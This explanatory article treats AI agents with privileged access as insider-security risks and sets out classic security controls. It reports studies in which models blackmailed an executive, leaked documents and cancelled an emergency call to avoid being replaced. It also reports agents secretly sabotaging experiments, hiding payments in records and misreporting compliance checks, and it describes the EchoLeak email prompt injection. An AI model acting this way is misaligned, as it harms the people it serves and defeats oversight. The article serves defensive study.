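# AI systems with privileged access as an insider-security risk, and how they come to be trusted

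## What makes a system with access an insider

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, data and permissions that let it carry out tasks with little human intervention. Companies and public bodies use agents to search internal messages and logs, send messages, change software and sometimes operate equipment. This work often requires privileged access, which is permission to read, change or operate things that ordinary users cannot. Security departments have long worried about people with this access, such as system administrators and maintenance contractors. They call this insider risk, and many now use the term for AI agents too.

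"Insider" describes a position of access, regardless of conduct. A new payroll clerk is an insider from the first morning, so a sensible employer limits what the clerk can do and records what the clerk does from then on. Operators likewise treat an AI agent with privileged access as a risk because of its position. They may widen its access in steps as they gather evidence about its behaviour.

### Definitions

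A widely used American definition comes from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which sets standards for insider-threat programmes in US federal agencies. It defines the threat as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States, whether by espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure or the loss or degradation of resources. The glossary entry *insider threat* from NIST, the US standards institute, has the same wording. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also advises private companies, and the general definition in its *Defining Insider Threats* covers harm to any organisation, whether the act is malicious, complacent or accidental.

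*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces these definitions to two elements. An insider has authorised access to information, equipment, networks, people or other resources, and takes an action that can do damage, intentionally or not. The memorandum is from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network. It concerns national security, but the two elements apply to a hospital or a bank with little change.

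Neither element requires malice. CISA gives the example of an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. People disagree about whether a language model can intend anything, but an agent that can open the customer database and might leak it poses an insider risk either way.

CISA defines an insider as "any person who has or had authorized access" to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, and Pistillo and colleagues found that most official frameworks likewise refer to "a person" or to "personnel". That wording fits machines less well, but the rest of CISA's definition is still useful for agents. The word "had" covers access that outlasts its purpose, which happens easily when nobody cancels an agent's credentials. The definition also covers knowledge of an organisation, with or without a working login.

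### Three kinds of access

It helps to separate what an agent can read, whom it can communicate with and what it can control.

An agent that can only read files can't damage them, but it still has access to what they contain. SC Media's *Why teams must take a least-privileged access approach in the AI era* leaves out the contents and more or less treats reading as harmless. On its account, an agent limited to reading files may cause no problems, and the trouble starts with permission to write, send or delete.

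An agent that answers questions about a whole company needs access to all of the company's documents, including salaries, legal advice and passwords pasted into chats. Few employees ever see all of these, but anyone who takes over the agent or asks it the right question gets access to all of them. The agent can also infer information that no single file contains. TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete* describes a hypothetical retail assistant that has no access to personal data. When a manager asks it which customers are most likely to cancel, it combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories to produce a list of identifiable people.

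Messages also reveal people's weaknesses: who is in debt, who is at odds with a manager, who approves requests without looking at them on a Friday afternoon. This information can be used for blackmail or to choose whom to ask for something and when. Logs and sensor readings show where the defences are, which alarms go off so often that staff ignore them, when the backups run and which machines nobody monitors. Even an agent with only read access can leak information through its replies to its own users.

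Permission to communicate gives a system more ways to send information out and lets it act through others. An agent that cannot pay an invoice can write to someone who can, or pass the task to another agent with broader permissions.

An agent that controls equipment or software can act without going through another person. Its commands take effect when it issues them, whether they delete a database or close a valve, and some of these actions are irreversible. A colleague can query a strange email before acting on it, but has no similar chance to question a command that deletes a backup.

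Some harmful behaviours require more than one kind of access. Pistillo and colleagues list behaviours that researchers have seen from models in laboratory tests, including blackmail, unauthorised whistleblowing and sabotage. Blackmail requires both reading and communicating, because the blackmailer needs a secret and a way to threaten its owner. Whistleblowing requires the same two kinds of access, and sabotage requires some form of control. An operator can therefore start to work out what could go wrong with an agent from its list of permissions, before knowing anything about the model.

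### Four routes to harm

An agent with such access can do damage by at least four routes:

- Mistake. An agent at PocketOS, a software company serving automotive businesses, met mismatched credentials during a routine task in spring 2026 and deleted a production database along with its backups.
- Manipulation by an outsider. A stranger sends a company a document with a planted instruction in it, and the assistant that reads the document forwards a confidential contract to the stranger.
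- Misalignment. An agent whose task is to cut cloud-computing costs deletes the logs that the auditors need, because storing them costs money.
- Tampering by a supplier or developer. An engineer at the firm that trains a model alters the training data so that the finished model favours one bidder's tenders.

The first example is real and comes from IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* The third is a hypothetical from TechRadar, and the other two are illustrations.

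Security researchers call the planted instruction in the second example prompt injection, meaning text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system takes it for an instruction. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developer or operator intended. It differs from a mistake in that the system may pursue the wrong goal competently, but an observer can find it hard to tell which has occurred. Somebody reading the PocketOS logs could describe the deletion as a blunder on the way to the right goal, or as an attempt to make the error go away regardless of the consequences.

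The routes call for different remedies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but that does not help against tampering. A tampered model already contains the fault when the customer receives it, and the customer's tests may never cover the one situation in which the tamperer intended it to misbehave.

The evidence for the four is uneven. Mistakes are common. IT Brew cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent, though such surveys count trivial and serious incidents together. Much of the evidence of misalignment that Pistillo and colleagues cite comes from controlled tests designed to provoke it, and they caution that a model that misbehaves in a test may not do so in use. They also cite a few anomalies outside the laboratory.

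### Controls older than AI

Computer security had developed its main defenses against insiders decades before anyone deployed a language model. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. They wanted to limit damage, since a program without access to the payroll cannot harm it, whatever goes wrong inside the program.

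For agents, the rule now includes a time limit. At an event covered in MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT said agents should receive temporary permissions for a specific task and keep none afterwards. At the same event, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned agencies against relying on the instructions they give an AI as a guardrail. The PocketOS case supports his warning. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm. ITWeb's *Every agent is a database user*, which appears to describe the same incident, notes that the agent's credentials allowed actions its instructions prohibited.

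Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a gap in least privilege. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. Hardy's example was a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to put debugging output in a file and gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to tell whose authority it was using.

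An AI agent is an unusually easy deputy to confuse, because it could treat almost any text it receives as a request. The problem can also arise without an attacker. The Hacker News' *Who Approved This Agent?* (2026) describes agents that several teams share and that have broader permissions than any one user, so an employee can use the agent to get what they could not get alone. One remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person instructing it have permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* calls this a composite identity. This check would have stopped Hardy's user, but it does not stop a prompt injection from opening the accounts through an agent working for the finance director, who is allowed to open them.

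For that case, organisations use separation of duties, which splits a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one clerk prepares a payment and another releases it. When AI agents are involved, the task is usually split between the agent and a human. In Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, Kevin Surace of the identity company TokenCore would let agents prepare and carry out routine work but require an authenticated person, not another agent, to approve anything irreversible. He has an identity product to sell, but excluding agents as approvers makes sense. Having one copy of a model check another is a weak form of separation because both are likely to accept the same false invoice.

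The last of the old controls is the audit log, a record of who or what took each action and when, kept where the recorded party cannot alter it. Many organisations lack a usable one for agents. If an agent works under an employee's account, the log records the agent's actions under the employee's name. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* reports a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency finding that 44% of surveyed organisations had little or no visibility into what their agents were doing.

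### A worked example

A rough formula shows how these controls work together. Expected harm is the chance that any one action is bad, times the number of actions, times the damage a bad action could do with the system's access.

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's supplier accounts and takes 20,000 actions a month. Suppose also that one action in 100,000 is harmful, and that a harmful action costs $500,000, the value of everything the agent can reach. The expected harm is 0.00001 × 20,000 × $500,000, or $100,000 a month. For a human clerk with the same permissions and error rate, the expected harm is only $5,000 a month, because the clerk takes 1,000 actions in that time.

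| Control | Factor it lowers | Assumed change | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $100,000 |
| Least privilege | Damage within reach | $500,000 to $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Separation of duties | Chance that a bad action takes effect | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Permissions that expire with the task | Actions taken with dangerous access | 20,000 to 5,000 | $25,000 |
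| Audit log | Repeats of a bad action, and damage where the record helps to undo it | Depends on how soon someone reads it | – |

The first three controls together bring the figure down to $250 because the factors multiply. The audit log has no number because it does nothing about the first bad action. It is useful for preventing a second one and for showing what to repair.

Of the three factors, the damage within reach is the easiest to know in advance, because an operator can work out much of it from the permissions. The chance of a bad action is the hardest to know, and how precisely a clean record can establish it is a separate statistical problem. The formula also assumes that bad actions occur at random. An outsider who manipulates an agent chooses the moment and the target, so a rate measured on ordinary days may be far too low during an attack.

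### Human and AI insiders compared

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. This is true of the two elements of the definition, but it overstates how similar the risks are to manage, because speed, copying, deterrence and personal history all work differently for AI models.

Speed is the plainest difference. ITWeb reports that the deletion of the database and its backups took nine seconds. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), research cited by CISA found that organisations took 81 days on average to contain an insider incident. The first figure is the time taken to do damage and the second is the time taken to contain it, but a response that depends on an analyst reading an alert is plainly too slow to stop a nine-second deletion. At the event MeriTalk covered, Nitin Pillai of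 the security company Appgate said his firm is building a switch that automatically quarantines an agent when it departs from its normal behaviour. Such a switch will sometimes quarantine a healthy agent, which is serious if the agent runs something critical.

Using identical copies of an agent can concentrate losses into rare, large events without changing the average loss much. Suppose the 20,000 monthly actions in the example come from 20 identical copies, each in charge of a separate $500,000. If the copies fail independently, the company can expect a $500,000 loss about once every five months. If they fail only together, because the same unusual input causes an error in all of them, the average is still $100,000 a month, but it comes from a $10 million loss about once in a hundred months. Twenty human clerks seldom fail together in this way, because they seldom have the same blind spot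 on the same day. A company that could absorb the smaller losses could go bankrupt from the larger one.

Deterrence mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine points out that companies have got away with giving staff too much access because social constraints and fear of the consequences keep most people from using it. Surace describes agents as "like interns with root access and no fear of HR", where root access means full control of a machine. Operators do have the advantage of being able to switch an agent off without a disciplinary hearing. This limits the damage afterwards, but it gives the agent no known reason for restraint beforehand.

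The comparison between models and human insiders is more even on personal history. Investigators of human insiders look for a change in someone's life. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024) describes a common story in which trusted and capable people face life challenges, change course and do harm. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, a training document for US defence staff, cites a report on known American spies in which 80% had shown behaviour of security concern and 25% had been through a life crisis. A model has no debts or divorce, but it also has no long record of service, and a supplier's update can replace it overnight with a model that none of the staff have worked with. However, an operator can test the same model in a thousand staged situations before giving it any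 access, which no employer can do with a person. The proposal by Pistillo and colleagues to vet models much as agencies vet cleared staff depends on such testing.

### Whether the risk is new

Some security writers think AI agents pose no new kind of insider risk. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. ITWeb makes the case at more length. An agent uses a database login like any other, with whatever permissions somebody once attached to it, and the question of who approved those permissions is 30 years old. On this view, an organisation can deal with most of the problem by tidying up its accounts, and buying special AI defences doesn't make up for leaving old accounts open.

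This seems right as a guide to what to do first, but Michael Scott, head of security at the data-access company Immuta, disputes the diagnosis in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026). Human employees gradually accumulate surplus permissions as they change roles and work on temporary projects, and security teams know how to look for that. An agent may act for several employees with different permissions and may create further agents to do part of the work, which leads to access decisions that nobody foresaw when the company deployed it. Scott concludes that companies should treat an agent as a less trusted identity than its user and should not give it all of the user's access.

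SC Media reports that 96% of employees do not fully use the access they have. Unused permissions do little harm while they belong to people who never think of using them. If the same permissions go to an agent that tries whatever might finish the task, the possible damage stays the same, but the number of actions and the chance of a bad one both rise. The objection is therefore correct about only one of the three factors, the possible damage. It also barely addresses misalignment or tampering, which come with the model and would remain even if the network's permissions were perfectly managed. Most of the people in this argument, on both sides, work for companies that sell security products, and none of them has produced incident rates for agents and humans with matched permissions.

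### CISA's Insider Threat Mitigation Guide

On September 9, 2026, CISA published the first revision since 2020 of its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, its main handbook on the subject. *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (Mascellino, 2026) says the guide's new AI material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. According to Security Today's somewhat wider account, CISA warns that outsiders could deceive employees with AI-written phishing messages or deepfakes, and that insiders with privileged access could poison training data, alter a model's parameters or leak information through unapproved AI tools. In these accounts, the guide treats AI as a tool for deceiving staff and as something staff might misuse or sabotage.

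According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), CISA's guide does not cover the insider risk created by AI systems themselves. However, Rex Booth, security chief at the identity company SailPoint, counts AI agents as possible insiders in *Security Experts Discuss CISA’s Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026). CISA has addressed the problem separately: six weeks after the guide came out, it joined NIST and the National Security Agency in listing ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). A company that follows only the insider guide will have a programme that covers its staff but not its AI agents.

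## Experiments in which models read company mail and controlled an alarm

*Agentic Misalignment*, which the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2025, is the best-known test of whether AI agents would act against the organisation that runs them. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers access to a fictional company's mail and a reason to work against the company. The models sent blackmail messages, leaked documents and, in one scenario, cancelled an emergency call for a dying executive. Some newer models have misbehaviour rates close to zero in the same scenarios.

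### The fictional company

The first experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6. According to Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment*, which has the same title as the study, the model's job was to oversee email at a firm called Summit Bridge, where it read and processed every message. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) compares this to a manager's access to information. The model could also send email without anyone's approval.

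The model's assigned goal was harmless. In the version that *Good Models, Bad Choices* describes, the goal was to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model found in the mail that the company was moving to a "global perspective", that an updated system would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

The mail put two kinds of pressure on the model: a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction, and a threat of replacement. The researchers could include both, either one or neither. They also ruled out milder responses with messages saying that the decision makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. They did not instruct the model to harm anyone.

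### Blackmail and leaks

In the main blackmail experiment, the researchers applied both pressures and ran each model 100 times. They counted a run as blackmail only if Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the response an attempt at blackmail and a text search found the right email address and threatening words. Willison gives rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. VentureBeat adds Gemini 2.5 Flash at 96%. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, calls 79% the lowest rate, but VentureBeat gives a range that starts at 65%, so 79% was probably the lowest only among the models in the headline chart.

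A few models sent blackmail much less often. iAfrica reports that the researchers left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because they misread the prompts and made things up. In adapted scenarios, o3 sent blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12%. These figures could reflect better training, or the adapted scenarios may have put less pressure on the models.

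The two checks missed some harmful behaviour. In one run that VentureBeat describes, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife about the affair, posing as an automated security system and citing a company policy that did not exist. That would get a human employee dismissed, but it wasn't blackmail because the model made no threat to the executive.

Many of the models wrote out their reasoning before acting, and they often mentioned the ethical problem. In its reasoning, Grok 3 Beta described the plan as "risky and unethical" and then recommended it. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused an action, but it does make it less likely that the models simply blundered.

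The leak scenario was set at a military contractor with sensitive defence blueprints. According to VentureBeat, all 16 models shared confidential documents in at least some runs when their goal conflicted with the company's new direction, even when nothing threatened to replace them. Leaking the documents required only the access that an ordinary email assistant has. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning cited national security to justify the breach.

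### The emergency alert

The third scenario also gave the model control over an alarm. The executive who planned the replacement was trapped in a server room, where the temperature had reached 67°C and the oxygen had fallen below a safe level. An automated system was about to call emergency services. The model could cancel the call with a function that VentureBeat describes as intended for drills. Both pressures were present, and the executive's death would prevent the replacement.

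| Model (2025) | Sent blackmail | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | – | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | – | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0% |

A model's blackmail rate was a poor predictor of how often it cancelled the alarm. Of the six models with both figures, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate and the highest cancellation rate. The cancellation rates come from Willison, who reproduces the study's chart.

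The researchers also ran a control version that gave the model no reason to let the executive die, and they excluded any model that cancelled more than 1% of calls in it. The ten models in the chart are therefore unlikely to have cancelled calls because they misunderstood the function. However, anyone in charge of a real alarm would want to know about the excluded models too, because a system that cancels emergency calls for no reason is also dangerous.

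This scenario is directly relevant to life-safety controls because the model did not have to break into anything. Alarm systems usually need a way to cancel false alarms, and the same access can be used to cancel real ones. The damage is also harder to stop than in the other two scenarios. An executive who receives a blackmail message can refuse or go to the police, but an executive in a failing server room cannot know that the ambulance isn't coming.

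Least privilege would have prevented this outcome, since an agent that handles email has no need to cancel emergency calls. If an agent must handle alarms, the call can go out unless a person confirms that the alarm is false, although this would waste some ambulance trips.

In these three scenarios, the researchers had given the models the mail access and the cancel function, which makes this a study of insider risk. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, incorrectly says that every model went outside its permissions and got into systems it was not authorised to use.

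### Changing the conditions

*Good Models, Bad Choices* reports that, with one exception, the models behaved harmlessly when they faced neither the threat nor the goal conflict. Either pressure alone was enough to produce harm. Some models used blackmail when the only pressure was replacement by a better model with the same goals, and the leaks occurred with only a goal conflict.

TechTalks points out that an attacker could exploit this by inventing a threat. A false shutdown notice from an outsider, for example, might provoke an agent into misusing its access. A filter that looks for planted instructions could miss the notice because it would contain none. Nobody appears to have tested the idea, but it follows fairly naturally from the results.

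The researchers also explicitly told the models not to jeopardise human safety or use personal affairs as leverage. VentureBeat reports that blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37%. Benjamin Wright, a co-author, called the continued blackmail a failure of model training. He also stressed that neither people nor other software monitored the agent's output in the experiment, and that such safeguards could prevent these harms. The researchers recommended human oversight of irreversible actions, need-to-know access to information, caution in assigning strong goals, and monitors that look for worrying reasoning while the agent works.

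In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It sent blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. Both figures are well below the 96% of the main experiment, so the question may have changed the behaviour. The comparison also isn't controlled, since the researchers did not choose which conclusion the model reached in each run. Still, the result suggests that a model can behave better in a test than in use, which is a problem for anyone who relies on tests to decide how much access to grant.

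### Criticisms and replies

The researchers conceded early on that the scenarios were contrived, and they called the alarm scenario "extremely contrived". They wrote that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", as Nolan reports, and that real deployments usually offer other options. They also acknowledged a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The prompts placed the affair and the shutdown close together, and a model may tend to use whatever striking facts it receives, much as a reader expects a gun in the first act of a play to go off later.

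David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Fox Business that the study was "irresponsible". He said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that the model was following instructions rather than scheming. Lynch does not dispute the number of attempts. He says in a post, quoted in the forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, that he went through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude and was then shocked that they also worked on every other frontier model.

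The researchers tried many prompts and kept the ones that produced blackmail, so Claude's rate is a poor estimate of its usual behaviour. This is less of a problem for the other developers' models, since the researchers had not tuned the prompts to them. The results for o3 and o4-mini show that the prompts' transfer to other models was far from perfect.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a more careful criticism. They compare research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In their view, the ape research attributed too many human traits to the animals and relied too much on anecdotes. They also compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one, so the performance is a poor guide to how the actor behaves off stage.

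This seems at least partly right about the cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own later investigation, suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But this explanation should not reassure operators much, because a model with real permissions sends a real email even when it is playing a role.

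Critics also pointed to the lack of real cases. The authors said in 2025 that they knew of none, and Sacks said the same about a year later. *Good Models, Bad Choices* concludes that these were "corner cases" and that existing training keeps models in check in ordinary use. That may be true, but Lynch told VentureBeat that another explanation was that permission barriers mostly prevented the AI systems of the time from taking such actions. If so, the lack of known cases is weak evidence about agents with wider access.

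There has since been at least one partial counterexample. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun, whose contribution to the software library matplotlib was rejected by a volunteer maintainer. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent held no secret and had no privileged access, so the case only partly resembles the blackmail scenario.

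### Possibility and frequency

The study's strongest claim is that safety training can fail, as it did in some situations with these models, which developers had trained to be helpful and harmless. A single reproducible failure is enough to refute the claim that safety training reliably prevents such behaviour, no matter how long the researchers searched for it.

How often agents behave this way in real use depends on how often they meet a situation like this and how often they then misbehave. The researchers measured only the rate of misbehaviour, in a few situations selected because they produced harm. Suppose a model sends blackmail in 96% of such situations. A million agents would then produce about one case a year if one in a million met such a situation each year, and 960 if one in a thousand did. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the true one, and we would not learn this by running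 the same scenario more times.

### How newer models score

*From 8B to Frontier* is an independent 2026 replication, posted on the forum LessWrong without peer review. It used the original software to test 22 models from nine developers on the blackmail scenario and ten of those models on the other two scenarios, with 100 runs per condition. The table gives some of its results from runs without added safety instructions.

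| Model | Sent blackmail | Leaked documents | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also scored 0% on blackmail. The five Claude and GPT models near zero stayed there even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions. The behaviour is therefore avoidable in language models, but it had not disappeared from the industry. An operator who switches models could replace one that almost never blackmailed in this test with one that did so in nearly every run.

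The same model's behaviour can also differ greatly between scenarios. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 sent blackmail in 71% of runs and cancelled the emergency call in 4%. Qwen 2.5 7B would pass a test that covered only blackmail, which the authors attribute to its inability to carry out the plan. But it leaked documents in about half of the runs. TechTalks suggested in 2025 that developers use the smallest model that can do a job, to reduce unpredictable behaviour. These results make that advice doubtful as a safety measure, since the small Ministral 8B leaked documents in 98% of runs.

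Instructions made a large difference to some models. Telling DeepSeek V4 Pro not to jeopardise human safety cut its cancellations from 91% to between 10% and 13% and its leaks from 54% to 12%, but its blackmail only from 99% to 64%. Telling it that all strategies were acceptable raised its leaks to 100%. A few lines in a prompt can therefore undo much of the benefit, even if their author only meant to encourage initiative.

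GPT-4.1 sent blackmail in 91% of runs in the replication and 80% in the original study. Small differences between models in either table are therefore weak evidence that the models behave differently.

### The training changes Anthropic credits

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a company summary of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, states that as of May 2026, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has sent blackmail in this evaluation. The researchers attribute the earlier blackmail to safety training that, at the time of Claude 4, consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. They think that a model using tools fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, including science fiction about hostile machines.

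The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of generated scenarios that resembled the evaluation, paired with responses that avoided the harmful option. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced the rate to about 3%, and using a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

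A quite different dataset worked as well with a small fraction of the text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, with no tools and no threat to the model. Kutasov and colleagues prefer this approach because the training looks so unlike the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to situations nobody thought to test. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to the ordinary safety exercises also helped, even though the exercises never required the tools.

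The zero scores of different Claude models are not equally reliable. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the evaluation, so their scores may partly reflect that practice. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 and later models on those scenarios, so their scores are better evidence. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues write that they cannot rule out scenarios in which Claude would take harmful action.

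IT Brief Australia reports a further experiment on an unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which sent blackmail messages in 22% of runs. Strengthening a pattern of internal activity that Anthropic researchers had linked to the concept of desperation raised that rate, and strengthening a pattern linked to calm lowered it. The pressure in the scenario therefore seems to lead to blackmail at least partly through internal activity that researchers can measure.

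### Whether the models recognise the test

The low scores could also reflect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. *From 8B to Frontier* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 states that the scenario is a test and describes how the scenario tries to manipulate it. One commenter suggested that such awareness might explain the zeros. The scenarios have been public since June 2025, so newer models may have read about them in training.

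A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In tests where Claude declined to blackmail anyone and did not mention being tested, the tool still produced sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". These sentences are interpretations and could be wrong, but they make a model's silence weaker evidence that it has not recognised a test.

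Two findings suggest that recognition is not the whole explanation. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their training experiments on models that had finished their initial training before the study came out. Those models could not have read about the scenarios, yet the rate still fell to about 1%, though they could still have noticed something artificial about the tests. In a newer test by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in four of the eight in which it did not. This is weak evidence because there were so few runs, but suspicion of a test did not lead this model to behave well.

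### New failures in 2026

Lynch and colleagues built new scenarios for models that had mostly stopped sending blackmail and for some that had not. In the sabotage scenario, the project lead at a fictional AI laboratory had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did.

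Many of the others interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on blackmail in the replication, blocked or changed the experiment without authorisation in 13 of 20 runs and told the team. GPT-5.5 did so in seven. An open intervention is much easier to reverse than a secret one, but both go beyond the agent's scope, the set of actions and resources the operator has authorised. An agent that halted a hospital's oxygen supply on its own judgment, for example, could do serious damage.

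Another scenario tested whether agents would help a dishonest human insider, not whether they would pursue aims of their own. A company founder asked the agent to tidy up records in a way that hid a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

The researchers caution against ranking models by these figures. They deliberately looked for failures, refined the scenarios using particular models and ran each model only 20 times, so a low rate may only mean that they did not find a version of the scenario that would have made that model fail.

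Another experiment is relevant to operators who use one model to check another. The researchers gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt stated that answering "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered incorrectly in 85.6% of 90 attempts. The error rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt stated that answering "yes" would have that effect. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

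A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%. Under that definition, the model returned no valid answer in about three-quarters of attempts, mostly because it declined to give one. A missing answer is much better for an operator than a false one, because the operator can see that a person needs to look at the case.

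## A mail assistant misled by a message it read

The models in Anthropic's experiments had a reason, within the scenario, to work against the company. An assistant with no such reason can do similar damage if an outsider misleads it. On June 11, 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that made this possible. An outsider could have obtained a company's confidential data by emailing one of its employees.

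### What the flaw exposed

Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams, can search whatever its user has permission to open. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) lists emails, spreadsheets and chats among the material an attacker could have reached through EchoLeak. The employee did not have to click on anything or reply, and Goldman calls EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

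The flaw, publicly registered as CVE-2025-32711, has two severity scores. According to GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high. Both scores reflect a serious loss of confidentiality and an attacker who needs no account and no help from the user. They differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, which seems right for an assistant with access to mail and files in other applications.

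No customer is known to have suffered harm. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's disclosure says there was no exploitation. CISA's assessment, three days after the disclosure, also lists no exploitation. However, Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said the attack could hide its origin from the user, so a victim might have had little to report. Microsoft was best placed to look for traces of an attack, but it also had the most to lose from finding them.

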